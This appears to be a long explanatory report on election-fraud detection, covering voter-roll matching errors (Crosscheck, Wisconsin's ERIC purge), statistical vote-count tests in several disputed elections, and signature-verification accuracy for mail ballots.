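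An error rate of one percent is a serious problem here because an estimated 1.6 million of the 2012 voters in the cleaned data also had a dormant registration in another state. If clerks wrongly marked 1.3 percent of those registrations as having voted, they would create about 21,000 false double votes, nearly the entire estimate. At Philadelphia's error rate, the national estimate would fall to about 10,000 double votes, or one for every 13,000 votes cast. Philadelphia's error rate may be higher or lower than the country's, though, and the audit couldn't detect cases like the representative's, where the poll book was wrong.

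The Heritage Foundation's *The Double Voting Problem* argues that it is relatively easy to vote in two states without getting caught, partly because some states do nothing with the reports they receive. It cites a man who pleaded guilty to voting in both New Hampshire and Massachusetts in 2016. This is a fair objection to inferring from the small number of convictions that double voting hardly exists. It is a weaker objection to the estimate by Goel and colleagues, which does not depend on anyone having been caught and allows for thousands of double votes. But their method would miss a person who deliberately registered under a different name or birth date.

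### What the Crosscheck matches were

Iowa then gave the same researchers its list of Crosscheck matches, with an added field showing whether the last four digits of the Social Security numbers agreed. Two different people would have the same four digits only about once in 10,000 times, so agreement is strong evidence that a pair is one person. The table below covers the 34,900 pairs from 2012 for which both states had the digits.

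| Which registration was used to vote in 2012 | Same four digits | Different digits |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the one with the earlier registration date | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the one with the later or unknown date | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither | 14,008 | 3,178 |
| All pairs | 25,987 | 8,913 |

The precision of this list depends on what someone uses it to claim. It was about 74 percent correct as a list of people with two registrations, but only 0.02 percent correct (7 cases out of 34,900) as a list of people who voted twice. Even where both registrations were used to vote, only about one pair in 200 belonged to the same person. Yet in 2013 Crosscheck circulated a count of nearly 1.4 million "potential duplicate voters", which readers could easily take to mean people who had voted twice.

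The one-in-200 figure also provides a check on the statistical method. Using only names and birth dates, the researchers' model had estimated that about 0.6 percent of such pairs between Iowa and the other states were double votes, compared with 0.5 percent based on the Social Security digits.

Crosscheck recommended that when two registrations belonged to the same person and the middle names were consistent, the state should cancel the older one. Indiana put a similar rule into law, without requiring Social Security digits to match. However, 2,542 of the Iowa pairs with matching digits belonged to people who had voted once, using the registration with the earlier date. Someone who registers in Iowa, moves to another state and later moves back may get the original Iowa registration date again. States also differ in whether the date field records when a registration began or when it last changed.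 Canceling the older registration would have impeded more than 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented. If double voting were ten times as common as these data suggest, the ratio would still be about 36 to 1.

The study has two important gaps. In 65 percent of the 100,140 pairs on Iowa's list, at least one state didn't have the Social Security digits, and the pairs with known digits may not be typical of the rest. Crosscheck's members may also have been unusual, either because they joined after finding a problem or because they worked harder to deter it. The missing digits are the bigger difficulty for a clerk, who most of the time could not have told a good match from a bad one without contacting the voter or the other state.

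### Whether newer matching software helps

Linkage programs have improved since Crosscheck and now score very well in tests. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested how well several programs could find North Carolina voters who had changed address among a million records, using only names and birth years. The results were checked against the state's permanent voter numbers. Two established statistical programs, fastLink and Splink, ranked the correct record first about 97 percent of the time, and a new method that uses language models did so 98 percent of the time. Language models helped much more when names were in different scripts than they did with ordinary American voter records, where they added little.

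In that test, every voter had a matching record in the file. Dasanaike also ran a harder version that removed the true match for one voter in five. The language model method still did well with a cutoff tuned to the task, but with a fixed cutoff its combined score for precision and detection was about 7 points lower, because it linked too many voters who had no match.

Searches for double voters are much harder than this because so few records have a true match, under 1 percent by Goel and colleagues' estimate. A program might find 92 percent of true matches and wrongly link 2 percent of the people who have none. If 8,000 of 10,000 people have a match, it would make 7,360 correct links and 40 wrong ones, so its precision, the share of links that are correct, would be above 99 percent. If only 100 have a match, it would make 92 correct links and 198 wrong ones, and precision would drop to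 32 percent. An election office that reads "99 percent precision" in a product brochure should ask what share of the test records had a match.

An election office usually can't measure precision on its own data, because it would need to know already which matches are right. *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage* (2025) covers how to estimate the share of wrong links when there is no unique identifier, and lists small overlap between the files as one difficulty. Some vendors instead report a *match rate*, the share of records for which they found any match, which doesn't measure whether the matches are right. *Match Rate Is Not Match Quality* (2026) audited 119 of one vendor's links between devices and voter records by comparing the age group and gender that survey respondents gave with those on the linked record. When the two sources gave the same state, age and gender both agreed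 41 percent of the time. When the states differed, as they did in 57 percent of the links, both agreed only 7.4 percent of the time. With five age groups and two genders, pairing people at random might have done about as well as that. The audit was small and covered a commercial product, and an election office with birth dates and license numbers should do much better.

### Wisconsin's suspected movers

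Moving is far more common than double voting, so a search for movers has a much higher base rate, and most of its flags should be correct. *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors* (Huber, Meredith and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on how many are wrong, using an unusual state policy in Wisconsin.

In October 2017 ERIC, the interstate data-sharing organization, gave Wisconsin a list of 341,855 voters who seemed to have moved. The state sent each of them a postcard. Only 6,153 replied that they were still at the same address, and the state took the other 335,702 off the roll. It could do so at once because it is exempt from the National Voter Registration Act. (A federal appeals court stopped Indiana, which isn't exempt, from immediately removing voters on the basis of Crosscheck data.)

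Some of the removed voters turned up for a primary in February 2018. Wisconsin reactivated 12,133 registrations because of doubts about the data, and printed most of the remaining names in "movers poll books" for the next three elections. People on these lists could still vote if they signed to confirm that they lived at the old address.

ERIC's membership agreement had prevented researchers from seeing its lists, but Wisconsin's poll books are public. Huber and colleagues collected the movers poll books from a random sample of precincts, containing 60,145 names, and looked up each name in the state's voter files from before and after the elections. They estimated that at least 4 percent of the people in the books statewide had voted at the address the list treated as out of date. These people had not moved, though they had been flagged and had not answered the postcard.

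The 4 percent figure is a minimum, because the researchers could confirm an address only when someone voted. They couldn't distinguish a person who stayed put and skipped all three elections from one who had moved. Among the suspected movers who voted somewhere in Wisconsin, about 9 percent voted at the old address. The researchers think this probably overstates the rate for the whole list, since voters who have moved are harder to trace. A rough calculation from the minimum gives a similar figure. About 41 percent of all Wisconsin registrants voted in those elections under their existing registration. If flagged voters who hadn't moved did so at the same rate, the 4 percent would imply that roughly 10 percent of flagged voters hadn't moved.

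About 28,000 of the flagged voters, or 8 percent, probably hadn't moved: 6,153 replied to the postcard, the state reactivated 12,133, and roughly 9,700 voted at their old address. As a form of review, the postcard identified only the 6,153 who replied, or 22 percent, far below the 95 percent of wrong flags cleared by the hypothetical reviewer in the worked example. The postcard's true share must be even lower, because some people who hadn't moved neither replied nor voted.

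Huber and colleagues recommend contacting voters more than once and by means other than mail. They suggest treating the 83,743 people whose postcards came back as undeliverable differently from the 251,959 who didn't answer. A returned postcard is some evidence that a person has left, whereas many people who haven't moved ignore official-looking mail.

Errors were more common among minority registrants. The researchers estimated each person's race and found that 6.5 percent of minority registrants in the movers poll books voted at their supposedly outdated address, compared with 2.7 percent of white registrants. Differences in turnout don't explain this gap. Among people in the books who voted under their original registration, about 10 percent of white voters did so at the old address, compared with more than 17 percent of Hispanic voters and more than 21 percent of Black voters. Asian voters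 did not clearly differ from white voters.

The cause of the gap is less certain. The researchers had expected apartment buildings and large households to be responsible, since both make records harder to match, but accounting for them barely changed the gap. Comparing people within the same municipality reduced it by about a third. They find it most plausible that minority voters move more often, which makes it harder to tell which of several real addresses is the latest, but they couldn't test this because they had no data on earlier moves. The Guardian's *Rightwing group nearly forced Wisconsin to purge thousands of eligible voters* reports a similar pattern in a later list of suspected movers, where people in nonwhite and low-income zip codes were more likely to be flagged and also likely to be flagged wrongly.

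Despite these findings, the researchers did not advise against using ERIC. Most people on the list really had moved, and a state that ignored it would keep many outdated registrations. The harm came mainly from treating a registrant's failure to respond as confirmation of a move, and the movers poll books corrected much of it at little cost.

### When nobody knows the right answers

The Iowa and Wisconsin studies each had some way to check a match, but software that monitors a whole voter roll for problems often has none. In *Evaluating the Quality of Changes in Voter Registration Databases*, Kim, Schneider and Alvarez (2019) worked with the election office in Orange County, California, to compare 252 daily copies of its roll made between April 2018 and May 2019. Their program linked each day's records to the previous day's and counted how many were added, dropped or changed. After removing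 the general trend, it flagged any day when a count was extremely far from the usual range.

The program flagged July 26 and December 21, 2018, when the county had dropped unusually many records, and December 12, when it had added unusually many. The researchers looked at the reason codes in the file and asked the election office. On the first two dates, the county had been processing change-of-address data from the Postal Service. On December 12, it had restored inactive voters who had cast ballots in November. Ordinary administration explained every flag, as it had explained the county's odd turnout figures that year.

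Precision for finding tampering or serious error was therefore zero. But there was apparently no attack during the study, so it can't show whether the program would have caught one. About 1 percent of records changed on a typical day, and a few dozen maliciously altered addresses could easily have gone unnoticed among them. The explanations also came largely from the office the program was monitoring. They are reasonable evidence of whether a batch update was intentional, but would be a weak test of misconduct inside the office.

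The researchers also searched the roll for duplicate registrations. To avoid comparing every possible pair, they compared only records that agreed on certain fields. Requiring the same first name, birth date and email address produced 8 pairs, while requiring only the same gender and birth date produced 20 million. They ranked 37 combinations of fields by how many false matches each was likely to add. The best 13 gave a clerk 7,781 pairs to check, the best 23 gave 14,746, and all 37 gave 118,109.

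The researchers had no list of known duplicates to test against, so they assumed that a pair was a true duplicate if their own linkage program classified it as one, using fields from the same roll. Their match rates are useful for deciding which pairs a clerk should check first, but they don't show how often the clerk would find two different people. The county's instructions tell clerks to keep both registrations when they are similar but not identical, because deleting an eligible voter is worse than leaving a duplicate on the roll.

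Royston, Greenberg and colleagues, in *Anomaly Detection and Automated Labeling for Voter Registration File Changes*, applied a similar approach to all of Iowa, using machine learning. They work for VoteShield, a monitoring project of the nonprofit Protect Democracy, and used their system with the Iowa Secretary of State's office in 2019 and 2020. The system counts each type of change by county and date. Looking for spikes within one county mostly turned up routine mailings, such as the yearly address-confirmation cards. Comparing counties with one another over about five weeks worked better, as did non-negative matrix factorization, a technique that reconstructs the counts from a few recurring patterns and flags counts that don't fit them. Analysts or election officials then investigate the flags.

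The team had only a few anecdotal examples of voters wrongly made inactive and none of malicious changes, so they compared the methods by adding artificial changes to the data and measuring how many each method found. Such a test can show which method is best at finding the kinds of changes its designers thought to add. Royston and colleagues acknowledge that a real attack might happen only once and take a form that nobody had modeled.

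## Statistical tests of vote counts and the knowledge needed to read them

When list matching links two registrations, a clerk can check the match by writing to the voter, but an analyst cannot check an odd vote total this way because ballots are secret and each total combines hundreds of them. In election forensics, analysts instead compare the totals with the pattern an honest election should produce. Every test relies on an assumption about that pattern, and someone who knows how local people vote and how officials count the votes has to judge whether the assumption holds.

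### Digit tests

Benford's law describes how often each digit comes first in many kinds of data. The probability that a number starts with the digit *d* is

P(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

so about 30 percent of numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5 percent start with 9. Money that doubles every year shows why. A balance of $100 takes twelve months to reach $200, and its first digit is 1 all that time, but it passes through the 200s in about seven months.

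Benford's law tends to hold for data that span several orders of magnitude, which precinct counts often don't (Lacasa and Fernández-Gracia, 2018, *Election Forensics*). If 800 to 1,000 people vote in every precinct and both candidates get between 45 and 55 percent, every count falls between 360 and 550 and none starts with 1. Honest counts from precincts of similar size therefore fail a first-digit test badly.

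For this reason, analysts usually look at the second digit. Benford's law predicts a much more even distribution there, from 12 percent zeros to 8.5 percent nines, with an average digit of 4.187. Analysts who use the test assume that honest precinct counts come close to these frequencies and that manipulation disturbs them. Walter Mebane, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, did the most to develop the test.

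Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011), in *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud*, objected that nobody had explained why honest votes should follow Benford's law or why fraud should break it. If many local officials falsified results in different ways, the added randomness might bring the counts closer to the law. They simulated two-candidate elections in 1,000 districts, with voters choosing the candidate whose positions were closest to their own. They created fraudulent versions by moving between 0 and 30 percent of the loser's votes in each district to the winner. They checked whether the average second digit of each candidate's totals differed significantly from 4.187, the average expected under Benford's law.

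| Simulated districts | Honest results flagged | Fraudulent results flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Equal size | 80 of 102 | 72 of 102 |
| Varied size | 57 of 170 | 68 of 170 |

With equal districts, the test flagged honest results more often than fraudulent ones. With varied districts, which are more realistic, it flagged 34 percent of honest results and 40 percent of fraudulent ones, so fraud made a flag only about 1.2 times as likely. If one result in ten were fraudulent, a flag would raise the probability of fraud from 10 percent to about 12 percent.

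Deckert and colleagues also used Ukraine's 2004 presidential runoff, which was held twice. The November vote was heavily fraudulent, and the Supreme Court ordered a new one in December between the same two candidates, under much closer observation. Using totals from 755 counties, they found that the average second digit for Viktor Yanukovich, who benefited from the fraud, was 4.37 in November and 4.28 in December. His opponent's average was 4.21 both times. With 755 counties, chance alone typically shifts such an average by about 0.1, so the test barely distinguished the fraudulent vote from the fair one.

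In his reply, *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"* (2011), Mebane concedes the main point, that a second-digit average different from 4.187 is not evidence of fraud. But he calls the simulation irrelevant because nothing showed that its votes resembled those of any real election. It also drew its random components from normal distributions, whose second digits generally don't follow Benford's law, so the test was bound to fail. He also objects to the large units, since real precincts never have 10,000 or 20,000 voters and the Ukrainian figures were for whole counties.

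He proposes changing the expected value instead. Voters who desert a hopeless candidate for a stronger one alter the second digits without any fraud, so an analyst should estimate the digits a normal election in that setting would produce and look for departures from them. In Los Angeles, he notes, the mean second digits of the presidential vote counts in 2000 and 2004 were far from 4.187, although no reasonable person believes massive fraud went unnoticed there. The test can also miss real problems. Mebane's earlier paper, *Election Forensics*, reports that the test found nothing wrong in Florida in 2000, despite distortions known to have affected many votes.

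Mebane is probably right that the simulation shows little about real precincts. But the method was attractive largely because it needed only the vote counts, and his revised test would require an analyst to know first how voters in each place were behaving strategically. Mebane himself called the usefulness of the tests an open question.

Tests of the last digit have a firmer basis. *What the Numbers Say*, by Beber and Scacco, proposes a test that assumes the last digit of an honest count is about equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9. People who invent numbers tend to round them, or to avoid repeated digits such as 22 because they don't look random. In Russia, Mebane and Kirill Kalinin found too many precinct totals ending in 0 or 5, and too many turnout figures of exactly 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100 percent. They linked the round figures to money that regions received from the central government,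 which fits their theory that governors used high turnout to signal loyalty. However, the assumption about last digits can fail without fraud at small polling stations. In a station with 20 registered voters, every possible turnout is a multiple of 5 percent.

### Turnout and the winner's share

A second family of tests uses turnout and the winner's share together. Suppose 500 of a station's 1,000 registered voters take part and 250 of them choose candidate A. If someone adds 200 false ballots for A, turnout rises from 50 to 70 percent and A's share from 50 to 64 percent. If this happens at many stations, a chart of turnout against A's share shows a trail of points running toward the corner where both are 100 percent. Lacasa and Fernández-Gracia chart Russia's 2012 presidential election, where the results are skewed toward that corner, and the Spanish Socialists' results in 2015, where they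 are not.

Turnout and support for a party are often related even in an honest election, although the test assumes they are roughly unrelated. If a party is popular with older, rural voters who reliably turn out, the polling stations where it does best will also have high turnout. To distinguish this pattern from ballot stuffing, an analyst has to know the country's political geography or compare the same places in two elections. The second approach was possible in Ukraine, where districts that had reported turnout above 100 percent in November reported 70 to 80 percent in December. Even there, the evidence that the court could not ignore was testimony from an official in the president's office that 1.1 million votes had appeared in the election commission's public count but not on the president's parallel computer system.

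A Russian-language paper, *Statistical study of the transcript of vote counts in multi-member constituencies* (2025), looks for stuffed ballots more directly. It uses transcripts that record the marks on each ballot in the order officials counted them. If one person filled in a bundle of ballots and put them in the box together, they may appear as a long run of identical marks. One test checks whether the longest runs could have arisen naturally. Another checks whether there are enough runs in total, since large blocks of identical ballots reduce the number. Both tests assume that each ballot expresses one voter's separate choice and that honest ballots are reasonably well mixed. Poll workers could create the same long runs by sorting the ballots into piles before reading them out, so a reviewer would need to know how the ballots were counted.

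### Classifiers trained on simulated fraud

Machine learning can combine many such clues, but a classifier needs examples of honest and fraudulent elections, and few real elections are reliably labelled as either. For *Novelty Detection for Election Fraud* (2022), Yamin, Jadali and colleagues therefore used a simulated election with 250 regions of about 2,000 people. One part of the team wrote the simulation, and another built the detector without seeing the simulation's code.

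The detector groups regions with similar populations and predicts each region's result twice, once from a poll and once from the results of similar regions. A program then learns the range of plausible results from these predictions and flags any actual result outside it. In an election without fraud, it flagged 2 of the 250 regions. When simulated fraud affected only 5 percent of voters in the chosen regions, it flagged none of those regions, though it did well when the fraud affected a larger share.

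The method assumes that similar, neighboring places vote alike and that polls have some predictive value. A popular local candidate or a factory closure could push an honest region well outside the expected range. At the same error rate, a country with 10,000 honest regions would get about 80 false flags, and the share of all flags that were correct would depend on how common fraud was, as with voter rolls. Lacasa and Fernández-Gracia note that the regularities a classifier learns may not be interpretable. A reviewer who doesn't know why the software flagged a region has little idea which innocent explanation to look for.

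### When experts disagree about the same count

Venezuela's 2004 referendum on whether to recall President Hugo Chávez shows how far trained statisticians can disagree. The official result was 59 percent against recall, and observers from the Carter Center and the Organization of American States (OAS) accepted it, but two exit polls had found about 60 percent in favor of recall.

*Election Forensics and the 2004 Venezuelan Presidential Recall Referendum* (Carriquiry, 2011) introduces a journal issue in which several teams used exit polls, the second digits of vote counts, petition signatures and data transmissions to argue that something had gone wrong. Another contributor and researchers outside the issue thought the evidence was not conclusive enough to say that the official results were incorrect. Carriquiry points out that nobody knew how many voters had refused to answer the exit polls.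 If Chávez's supporters refused more often, the polls could be far off without any tampering.

The voting machines printed a paper receipt for each voter, which went into a sealed ballot box, but nobody analyzed most of the receipts. Counting more of them would probably have settled more than running another statistical test.

### The 2020 US presidential election

Supporters of Donald Trump used statistical arguments to claim that Joe Biden had not won the 2020 election. Eggers, Garro and Grimmer (2021), in *No evidence for systematic voter fraud*, examined the most prominent of these arguments and found that each relied on a supposed fact that was either false or not anomalous.

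Nineteen "bellwether" counties had voted for the winner of every presidential election from 1980 to 2016, but Biden won only one of them in 2020. This was unremarkable, because most counties voted in 2020 much as they had in 2016, when many of the nineteen had backed Trump by large margins. A model based only on each county's 2016 margin predicted that Biden would win between one and two of them.

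Texas's attorney general told the Supreme Court that Biden's chance of winning honestly was less than one in a quadrillion. The figure came from the economist Charles Cicchetti, who tested whether Biden and Hillary Clinton, the Democratic candidate in 2016, had the same expected number of votes in particular states. They clearly did not, but that can happen without fraud because candidates and turnout differ between elections. Eggers and colleagues ran the same test on state results since 1960 and found a significant difference in 1,488 of 1,498 cases, so treating such a difference as proof of fraud would make nearly every American election fraudulent.

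In a video with more than a million views, Shiva Ayyadurai claimed that voting machines in Michigan had switched votes to Biden. Michigan voters can tick one box for a party's whole list of candidates or choose candidates individually. For each precinct, Ayyadurai compared Trump's share among voters who ticked the party box, *X*, with Trump's share among those who chose individually, *Y*. He based his claim on the finding that *Y* − *X* fell as *X* rose. But the slope of *Y* − *X* against *X* always equals the slope of *Y* against *X*, minus 1. If *X* and *Y* are both imperfect measures of Trump's local support, the slope of *Y* against *X* will be below 1, so Ayyadurai's slope will be negative even in an honest election. Eggers and colleagues found the same pattern in 32 of 35 Alabama counties in 2008.

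Other claims failed because their facts were wrong. An anonymous analysis said that Biden had done 5.6 percent better than he should have in counties with certain voting machines, including those made by Dominion. After accounting for the 2016 result, Eggers and colleagues found no such advantage, and some of their models showed a very slight one for Trump. The economist John Lott claimed that turnout was unexpectedly high in counties where Republicans had alleged fraud, by the equivalent of 150,000 to 289,000 votes. His comparison included Florida, North Carolina and Ohio, which had no suspect counties and had seen turnout rise less than the other states. Once the comparison allowed for differences between states, the excess disappeared.

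Post-election audits are better evidence that officials counted the votes correctly than refuting bad arguments for fraud, which does not prove the count was right. Dolan (2025), in *New research shows 2020 U.S. vote counts were extraordinarily accurate*, reports on a study of audits in 856 jurisdictions across 27 states. The study found an average error of a few thousandths of a percent, with no systematic tilt toward either candidate. These audits check the count but generally can't show whether every ballot came from an eligible voter.

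### Bolivia in 2019

Evo Morales, Bolivia's president since 2006, needed a lead of ten percentage points to avoid a runoff in October 2019. At 7:50 on election night, with about 83 percent of the preliminary count complete, he led by 7.87 points. The authorities then published no updates for nearly 24 hours. When they resumed, his lead was 10.15 points, and the final figure was 10.57.

The OAS, which was observing the election, expressed "deep concern and surprise" at the change in the trend. It then audited the election and published preliminary findings on November 10. Morales agreed to hold a new election, but within hours the heads of the military and police asked him to resign, and he left for Mexico. The legislature annulled the original election later that month.

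The OAS's final report said that Morales's vote share jumped once verifiers had processed 95 percent of the preliminary count, and that without this "massive and unexplainable surge" he would not have reached a ten-point lead. The statistical test behind this claim assumed that in an honest count his share would not jump at the 95 percent mark.

Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2022), in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud*, dispute both the assumption and the calculation. They use the term "early-count mirage" for the belief that an early lead will last unless someone cheats. Areas counted late often have different voters from areas counted early. In Peru's 2021 runoff, for example, the left gained as rural votes came in, then slipped at the end as right-leaning votes arrived from abroad, which embassies send by diplomatic pouch.

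In Bolivia, the vote shifted toward Morales late in the count because of who counts the ballots. Officials choose poll workers at random from the voters registered at each booth, so a booth with less-educated voters usually has less-educated poll workers, who tend to take slightly longer. Less-educated Bolivians were also more likely to support Morales. More than 97 percent of booths reported between 4:30 and 9 p.m., and at the busiest time a ten-minute delay moved a booth from the 36th to the 46th percentile of the count, so small differences in speed could produce a marked late shift. When the researchers accounted for education, region and how rural each area was, the trend flattened considerably.

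Bolivia's procedure could also produce a jump in Morales's share without fraud. Staff at a central office checked photographs of the tally sheets, choosing at random from those that had arrived. Suppose 100 sheets arrive and Morales's share rises steadily from 10 percent on the first to 60 percent on the last. If staff check the first 50 as they arrive, the fiftieth shows about 35 percent. If they then pause until the rest have arrived and choose from those at random, the next sheet will show about 47 percent on average. Verification did pause overnight, at 8:07 p.m., and a jump appears at that point in the count. The OAS had looked slightly earlier, at 95 percent of the count, a point it described as arbitrary in its report.

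Idrobo and colleagues found no clear jump at the 95 percent cutoff. The OAS had drawn its trend lines with a kind of running average that is unreliable at the edge of the data. When the trend is rising, the average is too low just before the cutoff because it uses only earlier sheets, and too high just after it because it uses only later ones. This creates a gap between the lines even when the trend is continuous. Replacing the running average with short sloping lines made the gap disappear. The formal estimate of the jump was 2.7 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.4 to 7.3, which is consistent with no jump but doesn't rule out one of a few points.

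The OAS had supported its finding with a second graph, based on the slower official count. Someone had sorted the times for this graph alphabetically, so that 7:01 p.m. came directly after 7:01 a.m. David Rosnick noticed the error once the data and code were public. Sorting the times correctly removed the striking late rise.

Good Authority's *Yes, Bolivia's 2019 election was problematic. Here's why* defends the Organization of American States (OAS) finding by comparing Morales's average vote share before and after 95 percent of the count in six of Bolivia's nine departments. It also argues that the trend changed sharply at that point. But the averages would differ wherever his share was rising steadily, so the comparison is weak evidence of a sudden change.

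Escobari and Hoover, working outside the OAS, took another approach in *Late-Arriving Votes and Electoral Fraud*. They argued for fraud using comparisons that included booths within the same precinct, where the late ones favored Morales more. Voters at neighboring booths can still differ, because Bolivia assigns them to booths alphabetically by surname, and surnames there are related to ethnicity, which is related to both education and support for Morales. In *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* (2024), Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez added that the early and late groups had already been converging before the interruption, which undermines a comparison that assumes they were moving in parallel. Mebane (2019) used a different model, which treats unusual combinations of turnout and vote share as signs of stolen or manufactured votes. It estimated about 22,500 "fraudulent" votes,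 too few to decide the result.

Besides making the statistical claim, the OAS auditors reported problems with the computer system and with tally sheets, some of which seemed to be in the same handwriting. The OAS's *Bolivia General Elections Final Report 2019* quotes the audit's overall conclusion that there had been "willful actions" to alter the results and that Morales's margin was uncertain. Digit tests and trend lines have no bearing on these findings, which depend on documents, computers and witnesses. CEPR, a Washington think tank that strongly criticized the OAS, accepts in *Observing the Observers* that the audit identified many real problems with how the election was run. It argues that none of the evidence showed a changed outcome or a deliberate attempt to change it.

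The OAS publicly stood by the whole audit. After the New York Times questioned the fraud finding in June 2020, OAS secretary general Luis Almagro accused the newspaper of bias, according to CEPR's *The OAS's Favorite Electoral Authority in Bolivia Just Slammed the OAS*. In a later dispute over a study for Bolivia's attorney general, the OAS said that it would never be possible to guarantee the integrity of the data or confirm the outcome, as Caribbean News Global's *OAS General Secretariat reiterates the findings of the Electoral Integrity Analysis* reports. That may be true, but it is a much weaker claim than the original one, because poor controls can leave the true margin unknown, while an "unexplainable" surge implies that someone added votes. Idrobo and colleagues say they have shown only that the vote trends can be explained without fraud, not that there was none.

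### North Carolina's 9th district in 2018

In North Carolina, unusual figures pointed to real fraud. Mark Harris, a Republican, finished 905 votes ahead of Dan McCready in the 2018 race for the state's 9th congressional district. In Bladen County, registered Republicans cast only 19 percent of the accepted mail-in absentee ballots and unaffiliated voters about 39 percent, but Harris won 61 percent. He would have needed votes from some Democrats even if every Republican and unaffiliated voter had chosen him. He lost the mail-in vote in every other county in the district. An unusually large share of Bladen's voters had also requested mail ballots, and in neighboring Robeson County many of the requested ballots never came back. The political scientist Michael Herron later analyzed these anomalies in a study that Eggers and colleagues cite.

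Someone who knew the area could have suggested an innocent explanation. Many registered Democrats in rural North Carolina vote Republican, and a campaign may legally encourage its supporters to request mail ballots. A successful mail-ballot drive could have legally produced many requests and a lopsided result.

The state elections board refused to certify the result and sent investigators to interview more than a hundred voters, along with people who had worked for Leslie McCrae Dowless, a political operative paid to run an absentee ballot program for Harris. The board already knew of Dowless from complaints about the 2016 election. At a public hearing in February 2019, Lisa Britt, one of the workers, testified that they had collected voters' ballots, which is illegal in North Carolina for anyone but a close relative or guardian. She said she had signed as a witness to ballots she had not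 seen voters mark and had filled in contests that voters had left blank. The workers also mailed the ballots in small batches and matched the ink on the envelopes to avoid making election officials suspicious.

This evidence showed who had handled the ballots, what they had done with them, and that they had tried to hide it, which the vote totals could not show. It also gave Harris a chance to respond. His son, a federal prosecutor, testified that he had warned his father about Dowless, and Harris himself then called for a new election. The board unanimously ordered one. It did not have to prove that more than 905 votes were fraudulent, because state law allows a new election when irregularities taint the result and cast doubt on its fairness.

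## How accurate human reviewers are: experiments and audits

North Carolina's investigators could question the people who had handled the ballots, but a worker checking a mail ballot usually has only the signature on the envelope and one or more older signatures from the voter's file. In some offices, the worker has about five seconds to compare them. Researchers have tested how well people compare signatures, and auditors and courts have examined the decisions of real election offices. Researchers have also studied how officials respond to advice from a machine, though nearly all of that work comes from outside elections.

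### Laboratory tests of signature comparison

*Signature authentication by forensic document examiners* (Kam and colleagues, 2001) reports the first controlled comparison of laypeople with forensic document examiners, who compare handwriting for courts. Each participant in both groups received six signatures known to come from one person and six of unknown origin, and did not know how many of the unknown ones were genuine.

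| Group | Accepted a forged signature | Rejected a genuine signature |
|---|---|---|
| Document examiners | 0.49% | 7.05% |
| Laypeople | 6.47% | 26.1% |

Both groups made far more mistakes with genuine signatures than with forged ones. The researchers tried three ways of paying the laypeople for good answers, and the results did not differ significantly, so the laypeople's mistakes probably came more from a lack of skill than from a lack of effort.

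For ballots, the right-hand column matters most because nearly every envelope comes from the voter it names. Suppose a county receives 100,000 envelopes and someone other than the voter signed 100 of them. Reviewers with the laypeople's error rates would catch about 94 of the 100, but they would also reject about 26,000 genuine signatures, so only about one rejection in 280 would be correct. Examiners would catch nearly all of the 100 and reject about 7,000 genuine signatures, so about 1.4 percent of their rejections would be correct. Expert training helps a great deal, but at this base rate nearly all rejections would still be wrong.

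No county rejects a quarter of its mail ballots, so election workers don't behave like the laypeople in this experiment. Many work under rules that presume a signature is genuine, and they accept doubtful ones that a test subject might reject. This should reduce false rejections and let more forgeries through, but the experiment doesn't show by how much. When opponents of signature checks sued in Washington State, the Secretary of State's expert said that comparing forensic examiners with election staff was "like comparing apples to oranges", according to The Spokesman-Review. One reason the expert gave was that the staff who screen signatures don't make the final decision. That difference justifies not applying the 26 percent figure to a county, but it isn't evidence that the staff are more accurate.

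Later tests of examiners give mixed results. The Australasian professional society's statement on error rates (ASFDE (2024)) lists an error rate of 1.27 percent in Australian proficiency tests between 2005 and 2017, but also two studies in which one of the two kinds of error reached about 8 and 10 percent. The society, which has an obvious interest in the matter, describes this as a high level of accuracy. In *How signature complexity affects expert and lay ability*, by Scurich, Angel and colleagues, 45 examiners from nine countries judged nine comparisons each. They did better than chance, but their performance varied with the complexity of the signature. A short scrawl presumably gives any reviewer less to compare.

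A recent experiment more closely resembled an election worker's task. Herndon, Oskooii and Rios (2026), in *Bureaucratic Bias or Voter-Side Factors*, showed 1,797 Washington residents 24 pairs of signatures. Each pair had one signature written on paper and one written on a digital pad like those in driver's license offices. The same person had written both signatures in each pair, so every rejection was a mistake. Participants accepted only 55 to 60 percent of the pairs.

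This is much worse than even the laypeople did in Kam and colleagues' study, and the design explains some of it. The volunteers who supplied the signatures signed names the researchers had assigned them, and few people can sign a stranger's name the same way twice. Participants also were not told to presume that signatures were valid, and had no canvassing board (the officials who make the final decision on doubtful ballots) to correct them. Herndon and colleagues attribute the low acceptance rate to differences like these. The result is still a reason to worry about untrained staff. Washington did not require counties to train their staff until a legal settlement in 2023, which covered only some counties.

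### How many rejected ballots are genuine

Herndon (2026), in a doctoral dissertation, puts the number of mail ballots that election offices rejected nationwide in 2024 at over 580,000, with signature discrepancies the most common reason. Since voters returned about 48 million mail ballots that year, this is about 1.2 percent. In Washington's general election, the rejection rate for all reasons was 0.94 percent, including over 24,000 ballots with mismatched signatures, according to Beihl, in *Washington State 2022 Audit of Rejected Mail Ballots Offers Valuable Insights*. (Beihl describes this as a fall from 2020, but the 2020 figure left out late ballots.)

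In *Errors and Calibration in Mail Ballot Signature Rejections* (2024), the political scientist Alexander Street used Bayes' theorem to estimate how many such rejections are wrong, assuming plausible values for the accuracy of signature checkers and the prevalence of invalid signatures. Herndon and colleagues cite his result as more than 80 percent. Good Morning America reported an earlier version of the estimate, 97 percent, before the 2020 election.

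The logic is easiest to follow by working backwards. If *r* is the share of ballots that officials reject and *c* is the share that are invalid and that officials catch, the wrongful share of rejections is

1 − *c*/*r*

Washington's 24,000 mismatches in 2024 were about 0.6 percent of the ballots cast. If 80 percent of them were wrong, 4,800 were correct, which means the state received at least that many envelopes the voter had not signed. If 97 percent were wrong, only 720 were correct. Prosecutions are far fewer than either number, but they can't show how many rejections were correct, because many mismatches may involve no crime. Husbands sign their wives' envelopes, and roommates mix theirs up. Nobody knows how often this happens, so Street's approach convincingly explains why most rejections could be wrong, but its estimate of how many are wrong is much less certain.

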